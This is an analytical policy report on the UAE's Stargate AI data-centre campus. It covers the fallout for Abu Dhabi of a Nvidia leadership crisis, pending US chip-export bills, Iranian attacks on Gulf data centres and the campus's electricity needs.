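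Singapore and Malaysia now have roughly the same arrangement as the UAE, a license requirement with exceptions for American companies. The UAE is still better off because its exceptions also cover G42 and government agencies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the commerce secretary can add more countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The UAE already has a license requirement, so it would be harmed mainly by losing G42's exemption.

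### What the three bills would require

Three bills before Congress would go further. The AI Overwatch Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling their best chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The ban would cover chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chip sales.

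The sales ban would almost certainly not cover the UAE, which Washington moved into a group of close partners in July. The limits on remote use could apply to the campus if it served Chinese companies. The November rule already restricts that, but a later administration could withdraw the rule on its own, while it would need Congress to repeal a law.

It is less clear which countries' licenses Congress could block. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described all three bills as focused on China, which suggests that this power would not extend to partners. If it did, Congress could intervene in a future license for G42, but it would have little to review before 6 April 2027, because G42 does not need licenses until then.

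The Chip Security Act would affect Abu Dhabi most directly. It would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by checking their location or by monitoring stock. Faisal mentions no exception for allies. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a computer at a known place and measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Abu Dhabi or China, but it does not show who is using it.

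The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give partner governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

This bill would not restrict chip sales to the UAE. But if it held back Chinese chipmaking, Huawei would have fewer chips to offer the Gulf, and the UAE would depend even more on American suppliers.

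### Whether the bills entered the NDAA

All three bills were on course to become part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, but its final text was not yet public on 4 December. The House and Senate write separate versions and then agree on one. In July, Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow reported a move that same week to include the other two bills. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA by mid-October.

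House and Senate leaders then agreed to put all three bills in the final version. Faisal reported that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and that he gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported only that Scott had "signaled his support" for measures that committee lawmakers wanted in the package. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so any bill that stays in the final text is very likely to become law.

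The push to include the three bills began more than three months before the scandal, but Nvidia probably became less able to stop them in November. In 2025 the company lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's NDAA. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration again in September 2026. Two months later, Hancock wrote that the upheaval had given lawmakers "fresh ammunition".

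At the hearing on 3 December, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. Nvidia also has less reason than before to fight a ban on Blackwell sales to China. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200, an older chip that Washington licenses for China case by case. Its sales of less advanced chips there still brought in $2.4 billion last quarter.

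### The case for stricter controls

In the week Huang resigned, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass the three bills. When Nvidia took Huang back, Schumer said the administration's rush to reinstate him "underscores the need for Congress to act" and promised that Democrats would investigate any wrongdoing by officials or Nvidia executives, Huamani and Madhani reported. His argument now covered the government's conduct as well as chips. An administration that had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive might not supervise the company strictly.

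John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also wanted chip controls in the NDAA. His best evidence came later from Huang, who could not tell House investigators what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed and then conceded to the Senate that smuggling was going on.

This evidence makes a good case for closer supervision of the chip trade, but it does not show how many chips reached China, or that any came from a buyer approved by Washington. The argument for distrusting approved buyers is mainly that they could rent their chips remotely to Chinese customers, which inspectors who count chips cannot see. G42's former business with Huawei makes some lawmakers more willing to believe that it might do so.

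Senator Elizabeth Warren supports all three bills. She told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to, which would include chips for Abu Dhabi. She also criticized the July relaxation for the UAE, particularly the favorable treatment of MGX. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and is likely to chair it once her party takes control of the Senate in January. She may be the most likely of the bills' supporters to turn a debate about China into one about the UAE.

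### The case against

The administration wants to stop evasion without giving up foreign sales. In its statement on the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the country was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had even loosened policy on China by allowing officials to consider sales of chips such as the H200 case by case.

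The main argument behind this policy is that customers who cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this argument about the Gulf in 2025, and Huang still makes a similar one about China. Other opponents of the bills worry more about the industry. Five days after Huang resigned, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should protect American technology without harming AI chipmakers. China's government also objects, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains.

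Sacks's argument is somewhat persuasive when Washington refuses to sell chips, though G42 could not turn to Huawei without risking its American supplies. But the three bills do not appear to block chip sales to the UAE. His argument is mostly about the ban on sales to China and hardly applies to tracking, which allows a sale to go ahead.

Stronger objections to tracking are that it costs money, could fail, and may make buyers fear that chips able to report their location could also be switched off from abroad. That fear would be awkward for the UAE, which wants to offer other countries "sovereign" AI. But G42 has already accepted strict reporting to get its chips, so a location check would add less to its obligations than to those of a buyer who has never needed a license.

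### How much Congress can do

The Commerce Department issues export licenses, but Congress can change the law that governs them. A defense bill is a good way to do that because it is hard for a president to block. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

Stopping a single sale would be much harder. If the 30-day review in the AI Overwatch Act works like the existing review of arms sales, the president could veto any attempt to block a license. In 2019 Congress voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The new power would therefore help Congress draw attention to a sale but would rarely stop one that the president supported.

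The Trump administration seems willing to punish suspected intermediaries while protecting Nvidia and the customers it has approved. Trump backed Huang's return and made a fairly mild demand of Nvidia, asking it to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of export compliance, as Orton reported. The same day, his Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed.

The UAE benefits from that approach, and the reasons for its favorable treatment have not changed. It plays a role in American strategy toward Iran and, as Freifeld also mentioned, provides new business for US technology companies. Neither reason depends on who runs Nvidia or what happened at Megaspeed.

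The longer-term outlook is less favorable for G42. Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule, which shows that other parts of the government can push the Commerce Department toward stricter controls. Morrison Foerster notes that, despite some reversals, the United States has expanded its controls on advanced computing since October 2022. G42 plans to keep adding computers until at least late 2028, so this trend may affect it more than Trump's remarks in November.

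### What has changed for the UAE since 12 November

No license delay, new licensing condition or inspection aimed specifically at the UAE appears to have become public between Huang's resignation and early December. This is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because the Commerce Department does not normally publish decisions on individual licenses, and G42 does not currently need one. If officials slowed G42's imports informally, outsiders might notice only a late shipment, and neither government regularly publishes delivery figures.

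Some general changes do affect the UAE. Under the November rule, data centers must check their customers carefully, including who indirectly owns or controls them. This could mean extra work for G42 and its American tenants, because a customer registered in Dubai may have a parent company in China. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer could still rent computing power in Abu Dhabi for that purpose.

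The details of the rule could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies question the limit on computing power and how BIS adds linked data centers together. Both matter to a campus with many buildings on one network.

Nvidia also announced on 30 November that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for audits by the US government, Faisal reported. Core42, G42's cloud business, may well count as such a customer. If so, G42 will face this requirement as well as the customer checks that Washington introduced on 19 November. As Sam Winter-Levy predicted, Nvidia is already paying more attention to compliance, even with Huang back in charge.

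### Who would bear the burden

The measures differ in how much work they would make for a buyer who already follows the rules.

| Measure | Would it apply to the UAE? | Extra work for an honest buyer | Whom it would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November rule on remote access | Yes | Checking customers and their owners | Data centers that rent to Chinese companies |
| Nvidia's tracking software | Probably, for cloud companies | Installing and running it | Buyers who move or resell chips |
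| Chip Security Act | Yes, unless the final text exempts allies | Tracking chips or monitoring stock | Smugglers |
| AI Overwatch Act | Not the sales ban, but possibly the limits on remote access | Similar customer checks | Chipmakers and their Chinese customers |
| MATCH Act | No | None | Equipment makers and Chinese chip factories |

The Chip Security Act would do the most to stop smugglers, but it would also create work for every honest buyer. Large operators such as G42 could handle this more easily than small ones because they already track their machines to keep their clusters running. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on sales would not hurt the UAE, but it might make smuggling more profitable because Chinese companies would have fewer legal ways to get the best chips.

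Tracking could also help G42 when its exemption comes up for renewal in April. The company could show that its GPUs were still in Abu Dhabi without waiting for American inspectors to count them. But it would still have to open its customer records to prove that no Chinese company was using them.

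## How UAE officials and investors responded

In the four weeks after Jensen Huang resigned, Abu Dhabi's AI companies kept building and investing, and none is known to have commented on the crisis. Abu Dhabi has also invested heavily in AI outside the campus, mostly in companies that use Nvidia's chips rather than in Nvidia itself.

### No known comment on the crisis

By 8 December, no public comment on the crisis had come to light from G42, its chief executive Peng Xiao, Khazna, MGX, Mubadala, the UAE government or its ambassador in Washington. A remark in Arabic or to a small audience could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. Hancock described what worried Gulf governments in mid-November but did not attribute the concern to any official.

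During the crisis, an MGX spokesperson discussed the firm's profit on Anthropic with Bloomberg, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, had begun trading on the Nasdaq days earlier, on 19 November. The article was last updated on the evening of the day Huang got his job back, and it does not mention Nvidia.

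When Reuters reported in September that the war with Iran had forced changes to the campus plan, G42 replied that work was on schedule. The company is not known to have offered similar reassurance about Nvidia in November.

UAE officials had good reasons to stay silent whether they thought the chip deals were safe or were worried enough to raise the matter privately in Washington, so their silence is not evidence of confidence. The scandal involved suspected Chinese espionage and chip smuggling, and G42 had spent years persuading American officials that it had cut its own ties to China. Praising Huang could have annoyed his critics in Congress, while criticizing him could have annoyed President Trump and Nvidia, the campus's supplier.

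The closest thing to a local view came from The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, which suggested on 26 November that regional companies might benefit. Its article was not an official statement and is weak evidence of what the government thought.

### Positions taken before the crisis

Nvidia and its partners in Abu Dhabi had all made their plans clear in the weeks before Huang resigned. Nvidia's Ruth Berry said on 14 October that the war had not changed AI plans in the region and that the company remained committed to meeting demand there, Combs reported. She spoke two weeks before the scandal became public, so her statement offers no assurance about it. But it publicly committed Nvidia to the Gulf under Huang, and his successor would have found it awkward to back away.

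MGX's board met five days later. *Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026*, a report by the state news agency WAM in the UAE newspaper Al Bayan, quotes a post by Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs MGX and controls G42. He wrote that the board had discussed investments in the infrastructure and technologies that AI's future would depend on. Peng Xiao and Mubadala's head, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, attended. The same few people therefore oversee the campus and much of Abu Dhabi's investment in AI abroad, which makes it easier for them to take the same position in public, or to say nothing.

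The board also discussed using some of MGX's holdings to return cash to its investors early. If MGX sells shares in AI companies over the next few months, the sales may have more to do with that discussion than with the events at Nvidia.

*UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports that Xiao argued for exporting AI services at the Dubai AI Festival on 26 October, three days before the first press report about Huang. He said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes pointed out that this was an estimate of potential reach, and that G42 had named no overseas customers and published no forecast of export revenue. Without that information, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the crisis has set back the export plan.

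The government has a firmer goal for using AI at home. In April 2026 it set a two-year target for using agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations. That will require computing power even if the campus attracts no foreign customers.

OpenAI's latest agreements in Abu Dhabi came after the first report about Huang but before he resigned. By 3 November, the company had signed agreements on energy, investment and the use of AI in public services with the Abu Dhabi government, state investment institutions and energy companies, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, presumably for OpenAI.

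The agreements show that the expected user of Stargate UAE was still expanding in the country five days into the scandal. They are weak evidence of how the scandal affected the parties' plans, because most of the terms had probably been negotiated before the news broke. The financing talks could be better evidence, since the funds had not yet committed when Huang resigned, but it is not known how the talks have gone since.

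### Building and investing after the resignation

No UAE company is known to have canceled a chip order, left a partnership or halted construction because of the crisis. Several went ahead with new business.

On 17 November, while Nvidia's board was still refusing to take Huang back, MGX disclosed that it had joined a $5 billion funding round for Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google's DeepMind. MGX had invested in Isomorphic once before, in a $2.1 billion round. Bloomberg reported that MGX then bought more Anthropic shares in the initial public offering (IPO).

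MGX's purchase of Anthropic shares is the better evidence of what Abu Dhabi's investors thought during the crisis. Investors in an IPO usually finalize their orders in the last days before trading starts, and by then Nvidia had been without a permanent chief executive for a week. MGX was evidently still willing to put money into AI. But it may have promised to buy the shares earlier, and buying Anthropic shares is weak evidence of confidence in Nvidia or the campus.

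Another UAE company, Centix Global AI, signed a framework agreement for a 200 MW AI data center campus in Al Ain, in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026), published on 7 December. The campus would be as large as the first phase of Stargate UAE. Centix is not among the buyers that Washington exempted from chip licenses in July, so it would need a license, its own exemption or a tenant that already has either. Signing the agreement suggests that Centix still expects American approval, although a framework agreement usually sets terms for later contracts without committing anyone to build.

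The next day, Gulf Daily News reported that the campus's first two buildings were complete. The builders had been a few weeks from finishing when a supplier lost its chief executive, but that gave them no reason to stop. The completion shows that the crisis did not disrupt construction, but not whether chips are arriving on time.

A change in orders would reveal more, but the public would probably not know yet if G42 had asked Nvidia for written guarantees in November or asked AMD to supply a larger share of the next phase.

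The UAE was already redesigning the campus in response to the war, so even an obvious change of plan might have nothing to do with Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, described the new design as a network of smaller, hardened sites. If G42 now delays or moves a building, the redesign is the more likely reason.

In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install around 27,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia, using up to 84 MW. The first are due before the end of 2026, with much larger installations to follow from mid-2027. If deliveries to Humain and G42 both run late, the cause is more likely to be at Nvidia or in Washington than on a building site in Abu Dhabi.

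### Shares in Nvidia

Abu Dhabi's funds would lose money from the crisis most directly through any Nvidia shares they own, but it is unclear how many they hold. Hancock wrote that the Gulf's AI ambitions were strongly tied to investments in Nvidia, which could mean owning its shares or working with the company on projects.

Official filings may eventually help show whether UAE funds sold Nvidia shares. Large investment managers generally have to report their US shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The filings due in mid-November covered holdings on 30 September, a month before the scandal. The next ones, due in mid-February 2027, will cover 31 December. A fund that sold its Nvidia shares when Huang resigned and bought them back when he returned would show no change between these filings. Filings can also understate what a government fund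 owns, because shares chosen by an outside manager usually appear under that manager's name.

*Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares jumped on Huang's return. Even after that jump, a fund that had held the shares since their October record was still down about 30%.

### Stakes in companies that use the chips

Much more is public about MGX's stakes in companies that use AI chips. Abu Dhabi launched MGX with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Mubadala also owns part of G42, so Mubadala and G42 are both exposed to MGX's results as well as to the campus. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) gives the months of MGX's main deals in the first half of the year, and Varghese describes the later ones.

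| Company | Date in 2026 | Raised from all investors | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | January | $20 billion | Participant |
| Anthropic | February | $30 billion | Co-leader |
| OpenAI | March | $122 billion | Co-leader |
| Anthropic | May | $65 billion | Participant |
| Databricks | Reviewed by the board in October | $5 billion | Participant |
| Isomorphic Labs | Disclosed in November | $5 billion | Participant |

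All the investors together paid these amounts, and MGX's own share of each is not public. The best guide to the size of any one stake is MGX's profit on Anthropic, which it put at about $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November. That is two-thirds of the reported cost of Stargate UAE, but the profit is unrealized until MGX sells.

Some of MGX's backers come from outside Abu Dhabi. Its first fund closed in mid-2026 with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion more than its target, and had already invested in 14 companies. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that outside investors had provided the money, so they would bear much of any loss.

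Two larger figures are easy to confuse with this one, but neither measures what Abu Dhabi could lose if Nvidia ran into trouble. MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. Abu Dhabi's financial center, ADGM, reported more than $100 billion of AI capital in September. *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) noted that ADGM's announcement described the money as both held there and already deployed, and that a single fund, apparently MGX's, made up half of it.

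A shortage of new Nvidia chips would have different effects on the companies MGX has invested in. It would hurt OpenAI, which needs more computing power to grow. It would hurt Anthropic somewhat less, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon. SpaceX, which merged with xAI, might benefit. MGX's board noted in October that leasing out computing capacity was speeding up SpaceX's revenue growth, and a shortage would probably let SpaceX charge more for the computers it already has.

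MGX has also invested in other countries. With partners, it bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. In France, it plans to develop up to 3 GW of computing capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI company Mistral, which would get priority access. If Washington held back chips for the Gulf or taxed American companies that built there, Aligned's American sites might attract some of the lost business. MGX could therefore do well in a year when the campus did badly, so its calm in November is weak evidence about the campus's prospects.

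### The cost of the campus

The campus is a more concentrated risk, because Abu Dhabi cannot move the buildings or easily sell them. If the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE is spread evenly over its one gigawatt of capacity, the first 200 MW accounts for about $6 billion. Epoch AI's higher estimate would make it about $7.6 billion. It is unclear how G42 and its American partners are splitting the cost.

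Chips usually make up more than half the cost of an AI data center, and the owner can often pay for them in stages as they arrive. A delay at Nvidia would therefore postpone some of Abu Dhabi's spending as well as its income. The money already spent on land, buildings and cooling would be tied up, because a finished hall earns little or nothing without computers. Two buildings are now complete, so a late delivery would cost Khazna and G42 more than it would have a year ago.

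OpenAI connects the two kinds of investment because MGX owns part of it and G42 is building a cluster that it is expected to use. If the chips came late, G42 could lose income from the cluster and OpenAI could run short of computing power, which would hurt both of Abu Dhabi's investments. Joining the financing round that regional funds were discussing in early November would increase that risk.

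## Whether war and electricity are the tighter limits

Iran was firing missiles and drones at the UAE months before the Nvidia crisis, and the full campus would need about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now. Chips still matter most for the two finished buildings. For the last four gigawatts, the war is a bigger obstacle than the Nvidia crisis, and electricity could be the next obstacle.

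### Iran's attacks on data centers

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated against Gulf neighbors that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, so recovery from a strike can evidently take more than six months, even for one of the world's most experienced operators.

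In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE could be the next target. It included a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not yet public. Reuters reported that the nearby Al Dhafra Air Base hosts US troops and has come under attack. The base's air defenses may partly protect the campus, but a missile that misses the base could land on a data center.

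The two sides signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war, but the attacks continued. In July the UAE's air defenses were again intercepting missiles and drones (Pavithran, *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats*, 2026). According to Al-Eqtisadiah, satellite images that month showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them. Iran's statement is good evidence that it attacks data centers on purpose. At the end of August the UAE shot down an Iranian drone over its own waters, with no reported damage (Deccan Chronicle, *UAE Intercepts Iranian Drone Over Territorial Waters*, 2026).

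No strike on the campus itself is known, but official silence is weak evidence that there was none. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) mentions findings by the investigative group Bellingcat that suggest UAE authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes.

### The conflict during and after the Nvidia crisis

The fighting continued throughout Huang's absence. Two days after he resigned, Bahrain intercepted several Iranian aerial attacks, according to Emirates 24|7's *Bahrain intercepts and destroys several Iranian aerial attacks* (2026). The day after he returned, Iran ordered that the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, be shut "further" (Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026)).

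On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described peace talks as stalled. The United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war, and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports. Heavier fighting could resume. Iran's top security official said on 4 December that the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. President Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

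Trouble in the strait can slow construction as well as oil exports. DW reported in June that the blockades had delayed hardware deliveries, but it did not link the delays to the campus. Chips are light enough to fly in, but transformers, generators and large cooling machines usually travel by sea. Ships can unload at Khor Fakkan, a UAE port outside the strait, and trucks can take the cargo to Abu Dhabi. That route is not entirely safe either. A projectile hit a tanker anchored off Khor Fakkan on 6 December.

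### Spreading out and hardening the campus

Emirati officials began to review their plans for AI data centers soon after the first attacks. On 11 September, Reuters reported that they were revising the 5 GW project, citing six people familiar with the matter, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of the six said that a network of data centers across the UAE would probably replace the single large site.

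Two of the sources said the first phase would go ahead near the air base with some added protection. Reuters uses "first phase" to mean all of Stargate UAE, so the move to other locations appears to affect only the remaining 4 GW.

Spreading data centers across more sites limits how much Iran could destroy in one attack, but each new site needs its own grid connection, cooling plant, staff and air defenses. Scattered sites are also less suited to training the largest AI models.

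Officials were also considering building the most sensitive data centers, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Rock would protect the computers well, but the coolers that release their heat would probably stand outside, where a drone could hit them. Both emirates are closer to Iran than the current site, which would leave less time to intercept a missile.

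Three sources said the new design would include electronic jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. Another expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and other standards. This is compatible with the sources' account, because Khazna could finish the first buildings on the original site while officials reconsidered the rest. The six anonymous sources are fairly good evidence that a redesign was under way in September, but not of what the final design will be.

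### Whether tenants will still come

The war could also leave the campus short of customers. Khazna said in September that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand or confidence from the recent events in the region. But Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg, in a report Al-Eqtisadiah carried in Arabic, that the big cloud companies would probably change how they spread their data centers around the world to reduce their risk. He warned that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf's huge projects could become high-tech real estate with no servers.

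The American companies' behavior so far is mixed. OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad, though it said it was making good progress in the UAE. Amazon announced up to 50 MW of AI computing in Saudi Arabia by 2028, after Iran had hit its buildings elsewhere in the Gulf. That shows Amazon has not given up on the region, but 50 MW is only 1% of the campus's planned capacity.

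In June, Mohammed Soliman, who later expected the Gulf's chip deals to survive the Nvidia crisis, took a similar view of the war. He told DW that the political risk had changed but "the fundamentals haven't changed", since the UAE still had energy, land and the political will to build. Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO thought the conflict would do serious damage only if it lasted a long time and the UAE could not adapt. More than five months later the conflict continues, so it is closer to being the long war Sons described, and the redesign is an attempt to adapt to it.

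The war has helped the campus in one respect. When Washington relaxed its chip controls in July, it cited the UAE's role in the campaign against Iran.

### How much electricity the campus needs

The UAE used 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to an estimate by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in a company press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026). That is an average of 19.7 gigawatts over the year. Five gigawatts is about a quarter of that, which matches Zanon's estimate.

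The share is higher if the campus's 5 GW covers only the computers, because cooling and other equipment would then draw extra power. The press release's assumption of 18% extra is plausible for a modern building, though perhaps too low for a desert summer.

| Part of the campus | Energy per year at full load | Share of 2025 demand | Share if cooling adds 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 1.8 TWh | 1% | 1.2% |
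| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 5% | 6% |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 43.8 TWh | 25% | 30% |

These are upper limits, because no cluster runs at full power all year. Even so, the first gigawatt could use more than the 6 TWh or so that Wood Mackenzie expects all the UAE's data centers to use in 2030. According to the press release, the gap exists because the forecast covers ordinary rented data centers rather than giant AI sites. The consultancy may also have expected the campus to fill slowly. In either case, a low forecast of demand is not evidence that the country will run short of electricity.

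### Average and peak demand

A yearly average doesn't show the hours of highest demand, which matter most to a utility. The UAE needs far more power on a summer afternoon, when air conditioners are working hardest, than on a winter night. The grid must have enough power plants to meet the highest demand of the year, known as the peak load, plus a reserve in case some break down. Many of those plants are seldom needed in winter.

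Suppose, for illustration, that the peak is one and a half times the average, or about 30 GW. A campus drawing a steady 5 GW would add a quarter to the country's yearly consumption but only a sixth to its peak. In winter, existing plants could supply much of that extra power. In August, the campus would need its 5 GW on top of everyone else's demand, when its cooling load was highest.

Operators could pause some AI training on the hottest afternoons. The utility would then need fewer new power plants, but the owners' chips, worth billions of dollars, would sit idle.

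### Where the power would come from

The U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2025 announcement mentioned nuclear, solar and gas power but named no plants, and it is still unclear which plants will serve the site.

The UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, has a capacity of 5.6 GW, so the full campus could use nearly all its output. But Barakah already supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity. If it served the campus, other plants would have to replace the power that homes and businesses now get from it. A second nuclear plant would not help soon, since Barakah's four reactors took 12 years from the start of construction to full operation.

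A large solar project is a better match for the first gigawatt. In January 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, and EWEC, which buys the emirate's electricity, announced a plant with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which they expected to start operating in 2027. The batteries would store surplus daytime power so that the plant could deliver 1 GW around the clock. That is as much as Stargate UAE needs if its gigawatt includes cooling, but the plant will feed a grid that also serves other customers.

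Supplying the other 4 GW in the same way would take four more projects of that size. Gas plants need much less land and can run at any hour, so they will probably provide some of the power. The redesign complicates planning because engineers cannot finalize power line routes until officials choose the sites. Each smaller site would be easier to connect, but total demand would stay the same.

### Skilled staff, suitable buildings and rising costs

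Paul Bloch, a co-founder of the American data storage company DDN, told Semafor in May 2026 that the UAE's AI projects were short of suitable data centers, power and people who knew how to install the systems, as well as GPUs. DDN sells to G42, so Bloch has some direct knowledge of these projects. An executive at G42 also said that the war was discouraging skilled workers from coming to the UAE.

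The shortage of technical workers matters in the UAE because the country recruits many of them abroad. It did not stop Khazna from finishing two buildings by December, which should ease the lack of suitable space. But connecting and testing tens of thousands of GPUs requires different workers from construction, and many countries are competing to hire these specialists.

Bloch also said that large data centers that cost $100 million five months earlier now cost $200 million to $250 million. If that applied to all of Stargate UAE, its price would have risen from $30 billion to at least $60 billion, but Reuters still put it at $30 billion in September. Perhaps G42 and its partners had fixed many prices earlier, or Bloch was describing only some kinds of project. His figures suggest that later phases could cost more than expected, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much.

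### Which limit comes first in each phase

At any moment, one shortage usually holds a project back most, and easing the others does little until someone fixes that one. The campus's main shortage is likely to change as the project grows.

| | First 200 MW | Next 800 MW | Remaining 4 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No public proof of installation | Needed as buildings open | Mostly later models |
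| Approvals | G42 exempt until 6 April 2027 | Most chips due after G42's exemption ends | Probably up to a later president |
| Security | Near a base that Iran has attacked | Same area, with added protection | Sites under review |
| Power, as a share of 2025 demand | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Likely first limit | Chips | Approvals | Security |
| Strength of the evidence | Moderate | Strong on the date, weak on the effect | Moderate |

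Chips are the most likely limit on the first 200 MW because most of the other requirements are in place. Nagraj reported that the buildings are complete, and power demand is small, though no public report confirms that the grid connection is working. In September, Khazna was aiming to start up the 200 MW in the fourth quarter. When news of the finished buildings came out on 8 December, the company had just over three weeks left. Missing the target would not prove that Nvidia was slow to deliver, since installing and testing so many machines also takes time.

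The clearest obstacle to the next 800 MW is the end of G42's exemption from chip licenses in April 2027, though a renewal or imports by the American partners could soften its effect. The war is a close second. Builders kept working through the worst of the fighting, which suggests the threat alone will not stop them, but a direct hit could do more damage than a delayed license. Power is less likely to be the main problem if the solar project opens on time.

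Security is the main limit on the remaining 4 GW because G42 cannot build data centers until officials decide where to put them. G42 has less reason to order chips before then, so Nvidia's troubles in November could hardly have delayed this part of the campus. If there were a lasting peace, electricity would probably become the main limit, because the UAE would still need to find more power, equal to a fifth of its current consumption.
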